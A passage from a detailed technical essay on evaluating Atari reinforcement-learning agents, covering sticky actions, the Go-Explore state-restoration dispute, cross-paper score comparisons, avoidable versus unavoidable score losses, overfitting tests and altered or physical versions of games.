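The networks often outscored the routes they learned from. *First return, then explore* covers 11 games without domain knowledge. In seven of them, the final networks beat the average search score, even though the searches had played without noise. The networks tied in Freeway and scored lower in Solaris, Venture and Gravitar, where the drop was largest, from 13,385 to 7,588. These comparisons somewhat favour the networks, because each network could learn from the best of ten routes.

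### The dispute over deterministic training

One of Irpan's two main objections on the day of the announcement was that the best earlier results on Montezuma's Revenge came from tests with sticky actions, while Go-Explore's did not. Irpan expected that retraining the networks with sticky actions would resolve this objection, and the 12 December scores largely resolved it.

The more serious objection was about training. Go-Explore could restore the emulator to any saved position, whereas its rivals had to play their way back from the start each time. The backward method also relies on restoring positions, because it starts the agent partway through a route. A method that can choose where to start is solving an easier problem. Irpan cited research on simulated robots in which a wider choice of starting positions improved results more than almost any change of algorithm.

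Irpan also distinguished problems like chess and self-driving cars, where people want a solution and few object to how it is found, from most reinforcement-learning benchmarks, including Montezuma's Revenge. These benchmarks are useful only because researchers deliberately refuse some of the available help, so that their methods might carry over to problems without it. Training on routes from a deterministic game could also fail if a route depends on luck that no policy can reproduce. Irpan's example was an archer aiming at a tiny target in strong wind.

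In their note of 3 December, Lehman and colleagues replied that people who use a trained policy usually care whether the policy can cope with randomness, not whether the training process could. They expected most reinforcement learning to happen in simulators for the foreseeable future, because trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be unsafe. Since simulators can nearly always be made deterministic, they saw no reason to give up that advantage. They proposed separate benchmarks for problems that require randomness only during testing and problems that require it in training too. They acknowledged that they hadn't tested Go-Explore on the second kind, where another method, Random Network Distillation, held the record.

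The reply convincingly defends the trained networks. A network that finishes the first level 99.8 percent of the time under sticky actions is robust to them, however it learned to play. But the reply doesn't justify ranking Go-Explore above methods that learned without restoring positions, because restoring positions gave Go-Explore a large advantage. Lehman and colleagues themselves report that it solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying the actions that led to those positions.

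Ecoffet and colleagues accept Irpan's point about luck and call it the busy-highway problem. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy road and there is a bridge some distance away. A search that can save its position after every lucky step will eventually find a route straight through the traffic. This route is shorter, so the search keeps it instead of the one over the bridge, but no policy can learn to follow it safely when the cars move differently each time.

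Something like this might have happened in Pitfall. In the 2019 experiments, the networks failed to learn from the full-length routes, which averaged 70,264 points, but could learn from routes cut to about half the length, which averaged 35,824. The researchers suspected instead that the networks failed because some rooms look the same but require different actions. *First return, then explore* later reached an average of 102,571 on the same game, so the obstacle could be overcome. The paper also reports that unrepeatable luck was not a major problem in its experiments. It could be one in games where chance matters more.

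Irpan had written that a method with sticky actions throughout training and no control over where it starts would be worth attention. The final version of Go-Explore meets both conditions. It trains a network to return to a chosen position by playing the game, then explores from there. Its average score of 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge is more than eight times the best earlier sticky-actions score the paper found, which was 11,618. But this version used domain knowledge, and most of those earlier methods did not.

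Restoring positions gave a score almost 18 times as high, at 1,731,645, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The restoring version used about 20 billion frames in total, while the version that played its way back used 12 billion and its score was still rising. That version also ended each game at the first lost life, to avoid a bug in the emulator. Restoring positions therefore accounts for only part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to show why the two kinds of training need separate rankings.

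### What sticky actions cost agents that train with them

Castro and colleagues trained four agents on Space Invaders and Seaquest, first with the settings from each agent's original paper and then with Dopamine's defaults, which include sticky actions. They averaged five runs of each. The scores differed so much that the two sets of plots needed different scales, and they attribute the difference mostly to sticky actions. The ranking of the agents stayed the same in Space Invaders but changed in Seaquest. There, C51 was far ahead with the original settings, but IQN, which had been behind both C51 and Rainbow, took the lead with the defaults.

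We can't attribute this reversal to sticky actions alone. The defaults also end an episode when the game is over instead of when the agent loses a life, and Castro and colleagues found that this choice by itself can change scores dramatically. For C51 and IQN, the defaults also changed the schedule for reducing random actions and several other training settings. Rainbow still outperformed DQN with sticky actions, which is better evidence of how the noise affects results.

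*Human-level Atari 200x faster* gives scores for each of 57 games for an agent called MEME, which trained on each game for a billion frames. The scores without sticky actions are averages over six runs, and those with sticky actions in both training and evaluation are averages over five. This selection shows the range:

| Game | Without sticky actions | With them in both phases | Second score as a share of the first |
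|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 14,369 | 20,777 | 145% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 33.9 | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 29,748 | 27,055 | 91% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 12,437 | 9,429 | 76% |
| Breakout | 831 | 476 | 57% |
| Centipede | 245,892 | 63,793 | 26% |
| Chopper Command | 912,225 | 181,574 | 20% |
| Pitfall | 46,735 | 7,821 | 17% |

Different agents produced the two columns, so these percentages do not measure score retention. MEME scored lower with sticky actions in 41 of the 57 games and higher in the other 16. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human baseline scores 100, its average across all games fell by 15 percent, from 4,087 to 3,463, and its median fell by 9 percent. It needed 505 million frames to beat the human baseline in every game, compared with 390 million without sticky actions.

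With sticky actions, MEME's scores in Pitfall and Chopper Command were very uneven across runs. Its Pitfall average is 7,821, with a printed margin of 16,816. If that margin is a standard deviation over five runs, one run must account for nearly all the points. One run at about 38,000 and four at about 300 would produce these figures. In Chopper Command, one run at about 794,000 and four at about 29,000 would fit. Sticky actions may therefore have made a successful training run less likely, rather than lowering every agent's score by a similar amount.

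This also affects the paper's headline result under sticky actions, that MEME beats the human baseline in all 57 games. In Pitfall, that baseline is an average human score of about 6,460. MEME's average over five runs is higher, but probably only one of those runs beat the baseline.

The drop is much more consistent in Breakout, where the fall of 355 points far exceeds the margins of 6 points without sticky actions and 54 with them. The noise may make it harder to get the paddle under the ball in time, but the faulty training labels cited in the paper as the cause of MEME's overall decline could also contribute.

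### Comparisons between different protocols

In 2020, Go-Explore and Agent57, which learns a family of policies that explore to different degrees, both reached above-human scores on the hardest Atari games. *First return, then explore*, the Go-Explore paper, objects that Agent57 was tested on easier, mostly deterministic games without sticky actions. It leaves Agent57's results out of its main comparison but lists both methods' scores in a supplement, where Go-Explore is ahead in 7 of 11 games.

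MEME is a descendant of Agent57, and its scores with sticky actions provide a closer match. The table shows six of the 11 games.

| Game | Go-Explore, sticky actions at test | Agent57, no sticky actions | MEME, sticky actions in both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 412,848 | 63,793 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 9,352 | 9,429 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 18,756 | 7,821 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 | 19,489 |
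| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 | 28,386 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 | 2,583 |

The complaint about Agent57's evaluation is fair. Sticky actions usually lower scores, so Agent57's leads in Pitfall, Gravitar, Solaris and Venture may be partly due to being tested without them. Go-Explore's leads are harder to dismiss on these grounds because it achieved them despite the noise. But Go-Explore had the advantage of being able to restore positions during training, which Agent57 could not do. Nobody has measured the effect of either difference well enough to correct for it.

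MEME scores higher than Go-Explore in six of the 11 games and lower in five. Both were tested with sticky actions, but this comparison is also uneven because Go-Explore's games could last 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, while MEME's ended after 30 minutes. In a game like Centipede, where players keep scoring for as long as they survive, the longer limit could explain some of Go-Explore's lead. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* also lists most of the Go-Explore results as taking 10 billion frames, which includes only the frames used to train the network. The total was 30 billion with the ten searches included.

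The same paper compares MEME with two other agents, Muesli and MuZero, in one table without sticky actions and in another with them. MEME's scores change between the tables, but those for Muesli and MuZero are the same apart from rounding, because they come from earlier publications. Unless sticky actions had no effect on either agent, at least one table compares scores from different protocols. After 200 million frames, MEME's average is 16 percent above MuZero's in the table without sticky actions and 4 percent above it in the other.

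Mixed protocols can also make a field seem to progress faster than it has. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that give an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Published scores on Montezuma's Revenge had risen from 6,600 to 14,000 and then, with Go-Explore, to 400,000. But the agents had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, and only some had used restored positions or sticky actions.

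Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore trained every bonus method with the same underlying agent, Rainbow, for 200 million frames, and set stickiness to 0.25 in both training and evaluation. On Montezuma's Revenge, Random Network Distillation did no better than an older method based on counting visits, and both averaged close to 5,000 points. On the other hard-exploration games, none of the bonuses clearly beat ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration. Much of the apparent progress had come from better learning algorithms or from concentrating on a single game. Because the study standardised several settings at once, it doesn't show how much of the confusion came from sticky actions.

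### Protocols in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use all three protocols. Blüml et al. and *Deep Double Q-learning* use a stickiness of 0.25, while *CDRL* adds action noise only at test. Norton trained agents both with and without sticky actions. Weng's programs and those in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* played without sticky actions throughout.

These papers are too few to show how common each protocol is, but they suggest that researchers who train neural networks on the standard 200 million frames have largely adopted sticky actions, while those who use language models to write game-playing programs often leave them off. Such programs are easy to test, since rerunning a finished program with sticky actions requires no training.

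The Atari 100k benchmark measures how much an agent can learn from very little play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes it as scoring agents after 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. This definition does not specify the noise, and papers on the benchmark have usually left sticky actions off in both training and evaluation. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of agents that trained with sticky actions, even after the same number of frames.

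The small budget makes it hard to memorise a long route by trial and error, because 400,000 frames are only about 22 five-minute games. But the agent's play could still be brittle, so a test with sticky actions would be informative.

### Settings that a paper should state

To make its scores interpretable and comparable, a paper should state:

- the stickiness in training and at test, separately for each phase if the method first searches for routes and then trains a network
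- whether the sticky-action draw happens at every frame or once per decision, and the frame skip
- the value of ε at the end of training and at test, how long each random action lasts and which actions are in the draw
- the maximum number of random no-ops, or the source of any other starting positions
- whether the method could save and restore the emulator's state during training
- any information the agent or the search received beyond the screen and the score
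- whether an episode ends at the first lost life or at the end of the game, and the time limit
- the total number of frames, including skipped frames and any separate search
- the number of training runs, with a score for each run as well as the average
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the number of test episodes and how the random seeds vary between them
- the ALE version and any changes to the emulator software, such as the fix that let Go-Explore's score in Montezuma's Revenge pass one million
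- the protocol behind every score copied from another paper, printed beside that score

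## What a score drop does and does not show

An agent can lose points under noise because its policy relies on undisturbed play, or because the noise makes the game harder for any player. Score retention does not distinguish between these causes. To separate them, a tester needs to know how well the best possible policy would score in the noisy game.

### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Let S_best be the highest average score that any policy could reach with the noise on. The drop then has two parts:

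S_clean − S_noise = (S_clean − S_best) + (S_best − S_noise).

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, which even a perfect player of the noisy game would suffer. The second is the avoidable loss, which comes from this particular policy.

The archery example that Irpan used against Go-Explore shows how a score drop can combine avoidable and unavoidable losses. An archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wider one worth 50. Irpan gives no hit rates, so suppose that the archer never misses in still air, but in wind hits the tiny bullseye 10 percent of the time and the wide one 90 percent. An archer who learned in still air aims at the tiny bullseye and averages 100 points a shot. In wind, that average falls to 10. Aiming at the wide bullseye would earn 0.9 × 50 = 45, the best possible average in wind. Of the 90 points lost, 55 were therefore unavoidable, and the archer could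 have avoided losing the other 35 by switching to the wide bullseye.

The split depends on the strength of the wind. This table keeps the hit rate for the wide bullseye at 90 percent and varies the other one:

| Hit rate for the tiny bullseye | Archer's score in wind | Total drop | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 45% | 45 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
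| 10% | 10 | 90 | 55 | 35 |

In the top row, the archer loses 40 percent of the score while playing as well as anyone could.

Even an avoidable loss doesn't show that an Atari agent memorised anything. The agent may be replaying stored moves, but it may also play well only along a narrow route, or use a strategy that takes risks that pay off only without noise. Similarly, the archer may study the target before every shot and still lose 35 points by aiming at the bullseye that was the right choice in still air.

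The formula gives odd results for an agent that plays the noise-free game badly. Suppose a weaker archer aims at the wide bullseye and averages 40 points in still air and 30 in wind. The unavoidable loss is −5, because the best score in wind, 45, is higher than this archer's score in still air. The avoidable loss is 15, which is more than the total drop of 10. For such an agent, reporting only the gap between its noisy score and the best score possible with noise is clearer.

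### Estimating the best noisy score

Nobody knows the best possible average score under noise for most Atari games, but the average of any agent or person playing under the same noise sets a minimum for it. If that average is B, the tested agent's avoidable loss is at least B − S_noise, and its unavoidable loss is at most S_clean − B.

The usual comparison is with an agent retrained with the noise. Go-Explore's Pitfall networks regained nearly all of their lost points after retraining, so nearly all of that loss was avoidable.

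A low score after retraining is harder to interpret. If the archer retrains from the old policy and never tries the wide bullseye, the archer will still average 10 points in wind, and the whole 90-point drop will look unavoidable. Irpan had this worry about Go-Explore. An agent trained from scratch with the noise is a useful second comparison.

The estimate of how many lost points were avoidable can depend heavily on which agent is used for comparison. The Breakout agent that Norton calls seed 10, which had random vision layers, lost 325 points under sticky actions. The best retrained agent with random vision layers scored 37 points more than seed 10 under noise, so at least 37 of the lost points were avoidable. The agent with trained vision layers scored 272 points more than seed 10, which raises the minimum to 272 if both agents faced the same noise. The higher figure is closer to what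 the game allows, since the lower one reflects what one type of network managed to learn.

Scores from people playing under the same noise would also help, but Salimans and Chen gave no figures for the human losses they mentioned. The best possible score under noise is at least as high as a human's score under that noise. But the size of the human drop is a poor estimate of how much an agent must lose. People can't time their moves to a single frame, so a one-frame delay may lower their scores only slightly. An agent that earns points through exact timing could lose many of them however well it adapted.

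### Large drops in agents that react to the screen

Some games demand precise timing, and sticky actions then lower the score of an agent that makes every choice correctly. Suppose a game has 20 manoeuvres, and each succeeds only if a new action takes effect within a certain number of frames after the agent chooses it. With p = 0.25 and a draw at every frame, a perfect agent has these chances:

| Frames allowed | Chance of completing one manoeuvre | Chance of completing all 20 |
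|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 94% | 28% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92% |

Comparing an agent with a replay of its recorded actions won't show that the agent is reacting if a missed manoeuvre is fatal. When the manoeuvre must happen on one exact frame, the live agent and the replay both miss it a quarter of the time, and neither can recover.

Games also differ in how much a single mistake matters. *STORI* contrasts Breakout, where missing the ball once loses a life, with Boxing, where a player can back away after a bad move and try again. Its two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, learn to predict what the game will do and use those predictions in training. In one experiment, the game replaced 30 percent of their actions with random ones. The formula *STORI* gives for this is epsilon-greedy noise, although the paper presents it as a form of sticky actions.

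| Agent | Breakout, ordinary | Breakout, 30% random | Boxing, ordinary | Boxing, 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 (14%) | 84.2 | 39.3 (47%) |
| STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 (38%) | 86.2 | 29.5 (34%) |

DreamerV3's results fit the idea that Boxing is more forgiving than Breakout, but STORM's score with the noise was a slightly smaller share of its ordinary score in Boxing than in Breakout. Separate agents trained on each version of the game, so these percentages don't measure how much of its score a single agent keeps when noise is added. Each average also comes from only three training runs, and DreamerV3's ordinary Breakout score has a reported margin of 41.9 points. Its 14 percent in Breakout may partly reflect one unusually good run without the noise.

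These risks accumulate over long games, which is one reason strong agents can have low retention. An agent with a 99 percent chance of surviving each dangerous moment has a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 of them, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

Bad luck can also lower a score sharply in a short game. In the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that had trained on 10,000 mazes and navigated well lost about half of the maximum reward when a sticky action carried it one square too far, into a harmful object. In an appendix, they say they expect such accidents to happen about equally often to all agents, which would keep comparisons fair, but they also warn that the resulting bias is hard to estimate. The warning is more convincing, because an agent that stays away from harmful objects will have fewer accidents than one that passes close to them.

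### Small drops in agents with little skill

In Freeway, an agent can pass both noise tests without looking at the screen, because holding the stick up earns about 65 percent of the best score. One of Norton's agents scored 21.1 even though no unit in its two trained hidden layers was active, so constant values in the network determined its choices regardless of what was on the screen. The best agents in the same experiments scored between 33.3 and 33.8.

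Sticky actions don't affect a Freeway agent that always presses up, and random actions do little harm. If each random action is equally likely to be up, down or stay, it produces no movement on average, so the chicken's average speed falls by a fraction ε. Even at ε = 0.05, the chicken would cross the road only about 5 percent more slowly, ignoring any change in collisions with cars.

Norton looks for such agents by switching off their active units. In two Freeway agents that had scored 20.8 and 21.2, switching off the active units in the first trained layer cut the score to zero. Norton concludes that these units carried real information about the game. But units that are always on could produce a constant preference for moving up, and without them the chicken might stand still. The original scores are close to what an agent earns by always moving up. Counting how often each agent chose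 another action would help show which explanation is right.

Sticky actions during training keep pushing an agent slightly off its usual route, and it learns to recover from the positions it reaches. A test with the same noise produces similar positions, so the agent may pass it and still fail farther from that route.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in an agent trained on only 10 mazes without sticky actions. When tested with sticky actions at p = 0.25, it corrected its slips in one of those mazes and came within a few hundredths of the maximum reward, taking about 45 steps instead of 30. When it started in a different part of the same maze, it stayed trapped in a corner for all 200 steps. The researchers call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the stored responses still worked after small disturbances. The agent chose its moves partly at random, so it had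 probably visited the squares beside its usual path during training.

A tester can look for the edge of such a band by starting the agent in new positions, raising the probability of sticky actions or switching to random actions. The last two changes also make the game harder, so the tester needs to make the same comparison with other players if the score drops under either one.

### Whether noise detects or prevents overfitting

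The maze study covers two uses of noise. Researchers can add noise during evaluation to detect overfitting, or during training to try to prevent it. An overfitted agent does well in the training mazes but poorly in new ones.

In the simplest mazes, which were empty rooms with objects in them, agents reached the maximum reward of 2.1 on their training mazes however few they had practised on. Their rewards in new mazes were very different:

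| Number of training mazes | Reward in training mazes | Reward in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

These figures are averages over the three agents with the best training rewards in each group. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions added, those trained on 10 mazes did almost as well as those trained on 10,000. The test therefore missed a very large difference in how well the agents could play new mazes.

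The main experiments used the weaker rule, which repeats the agent's last requested action, so no delay could exceed one step. This explains why, surprisingly, the agent trained on 10 mazes still reached nearly the maximum reward at a stickiness of 0.99, where the delay was almost always one step.

They also tested the stronger rule, which repeats the last executed action. At a stickiness of 0.99, an action lasts for an average of 99 extra steps in a game of at most 200, and every agent failed. But at each level of stickiness, agents trained on few mazes scored almost the same as agents trained on many. The weaker rule therefore doesn't explain why the test missed the overfitting.

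Random starts were more revealing in some mazes. They exposed the agent trained in mazes with long corridors, which got trapped in a corner, but overfitted agents in the empty rooms still scored well. Neither method exposed an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with randomly assigned rewards, because it could find its way around those mazes from anywhere.

Training with random starts raised scores in new mazes slightly, and adding sticky actions gave similar results. In mazes with scattered obstacles, using both made it harder for agents to memorise large numbers of randomised mazes, but the agents still overfitted badly.

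Zhang and colleagues conclude that added randomness doesn't necessarily prevent or detect overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises their study somewhat more strongly, as showing that sticky actions and random starts often fail to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues agree that sticky actions expose algorithms like the Brute, and they recommend testing agents on separate levels even when a game is already noisy.

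It is hard to say how often Atari agents overfit in the way the maze agents do. In the mazes, a slip usually wastes only one step, and moving carries no penalty. Sticky actions would lower the score more in a game where a single slip is fatal, but the drop wouldn't show whether the agent had overfitted to its training levels. An agent that scores well with sticky actions can recover from small slips in levels it has practised, which is a narrower ability than playing new levels.

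### Altered games and other kinds of randomness

Action noise leaves a game's graphics and rules unchanged. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers could alter them with a few lines of code. They trained agents on 15 unmodified games using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, then tested the agents without further training on versions with different graphics, movement or rewards.

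The agents lost points under most of the modifications. In several games, they lost points even when the change made the game easier or affected only how objects looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Delfosse and several of the same colleagues, reported similar results in 2025 for altered versions of 17 games. The newer results come from three training runs per game, each of 10 million steps.

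Score losses on modified games can also be avoidable or unavoidable. If only the images change, the best possible score stays the same, so a player who recognised the objects would have no reason to lose points. But if a modification turns a bonus into a penalty, an agent that learned to collect the bonus will lose points, as would a person who didn't know about the change. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the difficulty or the best policy, and they advise testers to distinguish between types of change, but their headline figure combines all of them.

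Retraining an agent on the altered game would give a lower bound on the best score possible in that game, as it does with noise. This is practical in *JAXtari*, where an agent learning from images can complete 100 million steps on one GPU in under an hour.

Games can also contain randomness unrelated to the agent's actions. In one of *STORI*'s versions of Breakout, a block has a 25 percent chance of surviving when the ball hits it, and the player earns nothing for that hit. A player who hits the same number of blocks as usual would therefore score roughly a quarter less. STORM scored 32 percent less than in the ordinary game, so the change itself could explain most of its loss. DreamerV3 scored 77 percent less, although its uneven results in the ordinary game make that figure uncertain.

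An agent can also score well in a random game by avoiding the randomness. One version of Bank Heist hides the city blocks in 75 percent of frames. DreamerV3 averaged 850 points in it, compared with 562 in the ordinary game, by staying near the city gates and moving from city to city to rob the nearest banks. STORM explored inside the cities, and its score fell from 1,016 to 43.

DreamerV3's approach is the right choice for maximizing score, though *STORI* treats it as a shortcut rather than real robustness. Whether it counts as robustness depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know if DreamerV3 can navigate a city with hidden blocks needs a version of the game in which it can't avoid them.

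### Real delays

Sticky actions at p = 0.25 delay a new action by a third of a frame on average, and real equipment can add a much longer delay. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick while a camera watches the game on a small screen. About 165 milliseconds passed between the program drawing an image and the joystick registering the move, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

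The robot's delay of 165 milliseconds is about ten frames, or 30 times the average delay under sticky actions. With p = 0.25 and a draw at every frame, sticky actions delay only about one change of action in a million by ten or more frames. An agent's sticky-action score therefore provides almost no evidence about how it would cope with the robot's delay.

Raising the stickiness wouldn't reproduce the robot's delay either. A stickiness of 0.91 gives an average delay of about ten frames, but one in 11 action changes would take effect on time and one in 17 would arrive at least 30 frames late. The robot's delay is much steadier, so an agent can learn to act about ten frames early. A closer simulation would hold every requested action in a queue for ten frames before passing it to the emulator.

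Javed and colleagues also tested whether a policy would work on a different robot. They let agents learn six games for six hours, then evaluated each policy on the robot it had learned on and on another robot of the same design but with a different joystick. The policies did worse on the other robot in all six games, especially where timing had to be precise. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it.

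These agents could hardly have relied on stored moves, because the camera and joystick introduce small variations. They had also taken random actions at a fixed rate of about 1.6 percent throughout training, so practice with epsilon-greedy noise didn't prevent the drop. The agents' play improved in the two games where Javed and colleagues let them continue learning on the new robot, so at least part of the loss in those games was avoidable.

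### Interpreting a pattern of results

The conclusions below assume that the tester has run enough episodes to rule out chance and has compared agents under the same noise.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score drops sharply, and the live agent does no better than a replay of its recorded actions | Reacting to the screen isn't helping the agent recover | Check whether early deaths leave no chance to recover, then retrain with the noise |
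| The score drops sharply, but the live agent does much better than the replay | The agent reacts usefully, but may have a narrow route or face a harder game | Compare it with an agent trained from scratch with the noise |
| Retraining with the noise recovers most of the lost points | Most of the loss was avoidable | Compare the old policy with a replay to look for stored moves |
| Retraining recovers few of the lost points | The noisy game may be harder, or the retraining may have failed | Try another learning method or measure human scores under the noise |
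| The score drops under sticky actions but hardly at all under random actions | The agent probably depends on precise timing at the noise levels tested | Test several levels of stickiness and examine where episodes end |
| The score drops under random actions but hardly at all under sticky actions | The agent copes with short delays but not with some unexpected moves | Count deaths per thousand random actions |
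| The score hardly drops, but is close to that of a simple fixed strategy | The result says little about skill | Count how often the agent changes its action |
| The score hardly drops for an agent trained with the noise | The agent copes with the kind and amount of noise it practised with | Use new starting positions, stronger noise or a different kind of noise |
| The score hardly drops under noise, but falls when only the graphics change | The agent can recover from slips but relies on details of the image | Change one visual detail at a time |
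| The score hardly drops under noise, but falls when the rules change | The agent can recover from slips, but the best policy may have changed | Train another agent on the altered rules |
| The score hardly drops under sticky actions, but falls with a fixed delay of several frames | The agent copes with short, occasional delays but not with a long, constant one | Retrain with the fixed delay |
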